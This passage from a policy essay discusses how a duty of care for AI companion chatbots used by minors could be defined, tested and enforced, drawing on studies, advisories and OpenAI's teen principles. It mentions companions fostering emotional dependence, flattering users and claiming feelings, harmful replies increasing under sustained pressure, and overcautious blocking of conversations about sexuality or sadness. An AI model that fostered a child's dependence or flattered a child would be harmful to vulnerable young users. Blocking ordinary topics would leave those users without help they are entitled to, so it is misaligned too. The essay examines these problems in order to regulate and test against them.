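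The researchers showed participants extracts from real conversations on Character.AI. They chose eight extracts from 253 chat logs donated by eleven users aged 13 to 21, and each participant in the main study was to review four. This is better evidence than asking adults about companions in general, because participants reacted to what a companion had written.

Parents often judged a conversation high-risk at the first mention of suicide, flirtation or dependence. Experts paid more attention to how often a concern came up, how long it lasted and whether it was getting worse. Suppose a company's software scores each message for concern from 0 to 10. A first-mention rule would trigger at any message scoring 4 or more, while a pattern rule would trigger when the scores over two weeks add up to 12.

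| User | Messages over two weeks | First-mention rule | Pattern rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl who failed an exam | Says once that she wants to disappear (4), then plans her retake | Triggers at once | Doesn't trigger |
| A boy drifting away from his friends | Mentions on four evenings that he turned down an invitation so he could chat (3 each) | Doesn't trigger | Triggers on the fourth evening |
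| A girl in immediate danger | Says once that she plans to kill herself tonight (10) | Triggers at once | Doesn't trigger |

The first-mention rule would miss the boy, and the pattern rule would fail the girl who most needs help. Yu and colleagues suggest that systems may need both kinds of detection. In this example, the company could act immediately on any message scoring 8 or more and otherwise wait until the scores total 12. It would then respond to the boy and the girl in danger without raising an alarm over the exam.

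Whom the safeguard alerts also matters. Experts mostly wanted companies to contact parents only in a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm, because teenagers confide less when they feel watched. Many parents also wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying or disturbing characters. Under the experts' approach, the companion would probably raise the subject first with the boy who keeps turning down invitations. A message to his parents on the fourth evening might teach him not to mention invitations.

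A rule that requires companions to respond to patterns across a child's conversations depends on a record of earlier ones. Using that record may conflict with privacy rules such as New York's 12-hour limit on using what a child has said. A company there may be unable to have its companion respond to the pattern that an expert would look for.

The interviews also cast doubt on one of the workshop's firm limits. Twelve participants, seven of them experts, thought romantic conversations could be acceptable for some minors if the content suited their age and maturity. Six considered them unacceptable for anyone under 18. Participants agreed strongly only that sexually explicit conversations were unacceptable. The sample was small, and Yu and colleagues interviewed no young people about the extracts, so the results can't determine what the rule should be. But they show that people can read real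 chats and reject a limit that others with similar training call non-negotiable.

### What psychologists, UNICEF and OpenAI advise

The American Psychological Association (APA) published advice on AI and adolescents in June 2025. It warned that young people are likely to have "heightened trust in, and susceptibility to, influence from" characters that present themselves as friends or mentors (quoted in Gallagher, *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being*, 2025). Its suggestions to developers included periodically reminding users that they are talking to a bot and encouraging them to seek human company (Boise State Public Radio, *A new health advisory calls on AI developers to protect young people*, 2025).

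The American Psychological Association (APA) did not treat AI as wholly good or bad, and Kaminske notes in *AI and Adolescent Well-Being* that advice for a 12-year-old may not suit a 16-year-old. The *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (November 2025) traces much of the demand for emotional support from AI to loneliness, a shortage of therapists and the cost of care. A provider can't fix any of these by rewording its companion's replies. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry took a harder line in July 2026, telling families that companions "are not safe tools for children".

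UNICEF's guidance on AI and children is based on the Convention on the Rights of the Child. UNICEF asks governments and companies to support children's development and wellbeing, keep them safe, protect their data and treat them fairly. The guidance covers all kinds of AI, so companies still have to work out much of how it applies to AI companions.

OpenAI's principles are much more specific, though they bind only OpenAI. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) committed ChatGPT to putting the safety of users aged 13 to 17 ahead of other goals, encouraging support from people offline, treating these users neither as small children nor as adults, and being clear about what they can expect. The current principles, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), add that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has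 feelings or consciousness.

These principles are similar to the workshop's limits, and an engineer could act on them more easily than on the APA's advice. But they help only the teenagers whom OpenAI recognizes as teenagers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, OpenAI applies the teenage version when a user gives an age between 13 and 17 or when its software estimates that they are under 18, and it has not published the software's accuracy.

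The similarity between the APA's advice and OpenAI's principles is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the APA reviewed an early draft of the principles. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) announced that the two would produce guidance for families and clinicians together. This collaboration may well improve ChatGPT, but a regulator who wants an independent judgment of it should now ask someone other than the APA.

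### Testing replies over many evenings

Tests of a duty of care have to cover both what the companion does and what happens to the child. The companion's behaviour is easier to test, because no child needs to take part. A tester can write profiles of several teenagers and have a language model play each one over 30 simulated evenings. One might be a boy who turns down invitations, who begins by asking for help with a joke and ends by saying he has stopped going out. The tester would count how often the companion encouraged him to see his friends, claimed to be his friend, or failed to respond to the change.

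Single questions are a poor substitute for testing over long conversations. In the October 2026 test of ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds, harmful answers became twice as common once researchers kept pressing. The FIGS benchmark, also from 2026, applies pressure over five messages, far fewer than a lonely teenager might send in one evening. Neither test measured whether anyone became dependent on the chatbot.

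In October 2025, OpenAI published results from a test of "emotional reliance" that was not specific to minors. Other OpenAI models graded GPT-5's replies against the company's policy, and the share judged acceptable rose from 50.7% for the August version to 97.6% for the October version. This suggests that a company can reduce unacceptable replies within weeks once it decides to. But OpenAI wrote the policy, chose the cases and trained the model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain would appear on a test the model had never seen.

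In August 2026, OpenAI said it had begun publishing evaluations specific to users under 18. It listed self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content among the subjects they cover. It did not list emotional dependence, romantic language or claims to have feelings, although its principles forbid all three.

An outside assessment that October was much less favourable. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", partly because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules, so it has a reason to look for failures. This is an argument for having a third party test every product with a published set of conversations, plus some kept secret so that companies can't train for them.

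### Finding out what happens to the child

A companion can pass any simulated test and still leave the girl in the opening example unable to sleep without it. To find users like her, a company or an independent auditor could examine a random sample of minors' accounts for patterns such as rising use late at night or fewer mentions of other people. Adam's Law requires audits of compliance with the statute, but these need not look for this kind of dependence. Using donated chats, as Yu and colleagues did, avoids reading anyone's conversations without permission, though volunteers may differ from users who would not want their chats read.

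Questionnaires can add information missing from the chats, as long as they measure dependence and not just attachment. The APA's advice to parents shows how easily the two are confused. MindSite News' *Your Teen Is Probably Going to Turn to AI for Advice* lists warning signs that include calling a chatbot a friend, becoming irritable without AI, and pulling away from real relationships. Calling a chatbot a friend may only show attachment, while pulling away from people is much closer to harm.

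The most informative test would follow young users for several months and record how they sleep, how often they see friends and whom they last asked for help. With consent from the children and their parents, a company could randomly give some of them its current companion and others a version it expects to be safer. The company would also have to track anyone who left for another app. Otherwise, a version could appear to improve users' wellbeing only because it had driven its unhappiest users away.

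Such a trial has to be large. For an outcome that is simply yes or no, a common approximation is

users needed in each group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the share of users with the outcome and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose 20% of young users tell nobody but the companion about their problems, and the company wants to detect a change of 2 percentage points. It needs about 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.02², or 6,400 users in each group. OpenAI could recruit that many, but a small app might not have that many young users.

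Satisfaction scores are much cheaper to collect, but they can mislead. The girl may give the safer version two stars because it persuaded her to phone her friend and she had an uncomfortable evening, yet give the present version five because it soothed her, even though she phoned nobody. Complaints can mislead too, since a dependent user has little reason to complain until the app stops working. Both measures can still help identify a companion that is rude, broken or frightening, but a high score is not proof that the child is doing well.

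### Vagueness, paternalism, surveillance and cost

Critics of a broad duty of care say companies can't comply with it if they can't tell what it requires. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would have imposed a duty of care on online platforms, passed the US Senate in July 2024 but did not pass the House. According to *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, in Issues in Science and Technology, opponents argued that the bill threatened free speech, would be hard to enforce, and might cut vulnerable young people off from communities and information they needed. An overly cautious AI company could also cut them off by blocking every conversation about sexuality or sadness.

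Doctors and carmakers have duties of reasonable care, and professional standards define much of what those duties require. Regulators could do something similar for AI companions by publishing test conversations. They would then presume that a company had taken reasonable care if it passed the tests and acted on what it learned about its users, unless there was evidence to the contrary. This would make the duty clearer without turning it into a checklist. It won't help much with how warm a companion should be, where even Neugnot-Cerioli's experts couldn't agree on a limit.

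The charge of paternalism is harder to answer, because any theory of healthy development favours some ways of living over others. Yu and colleagues found that parents tended to want companions to reinforce the family's values, while experts wanted them to help young people explore. If a boy tells his companion that he likes another boy, a reply that an expert finds supportive may strike a conservative parent as harmful. The researchers propose settings that each family can adjust, but these could let a parent block such conversations even if the boy has no one else to confide in.

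A narrower duty would avoid some of this. Most families, whatever they think about dating or religion, would agree that a companion shouldn't make a child lose sleep, lose friends or find it harder to ask for help. A duty limited to such effects would leave out part of what the experts mean by wellbeing, including independent thought, but it would also give a regulator less power to decide what sort of adult the child should become.

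Almost every test that looks at real children involves surveillance. To notice that the girl has stopped mentioning her friends, software has to analyse what she says about them. A company could reduce the intrusion by keeping only a running score, deleting it after two weeks, and asking separately for permission to use her chats in research. Deletion matters because the data put up for auction in the Character.AI bankruptcy included risk scores for flagged users. Even if nobody ever sells the score, a teenager who knows it exists may feel inhibited, so the experts' high threshold for telling parents seems right, except when a child is in immediate danger.

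Small providers will also object to the cost, and most of them could not run a trial with 12,800 young users. But some of the work can be shared. OpenAI worked with Common Sense Media and everyone.AI, Neugnot-Cerioli's organization, to prepare ready-made teen safety policies, which it has released for other developers to use. A public body could also pay for one large trial of a feature such as memory and let every company rely on the result.

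Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, because a child can become just as dependent on an app made by a company with ten employees. Bernstein argued at the Brookings event that a company currently risks losing users to its competitors if it makes its companion less flattering and they don't. A minimum standard removes that risk only if it covers those competitors too. A small developer that can't afford to study how its companion affects children could still sell it to adults, or offer minors a version without a persona, memory, or messages prompting them to return.
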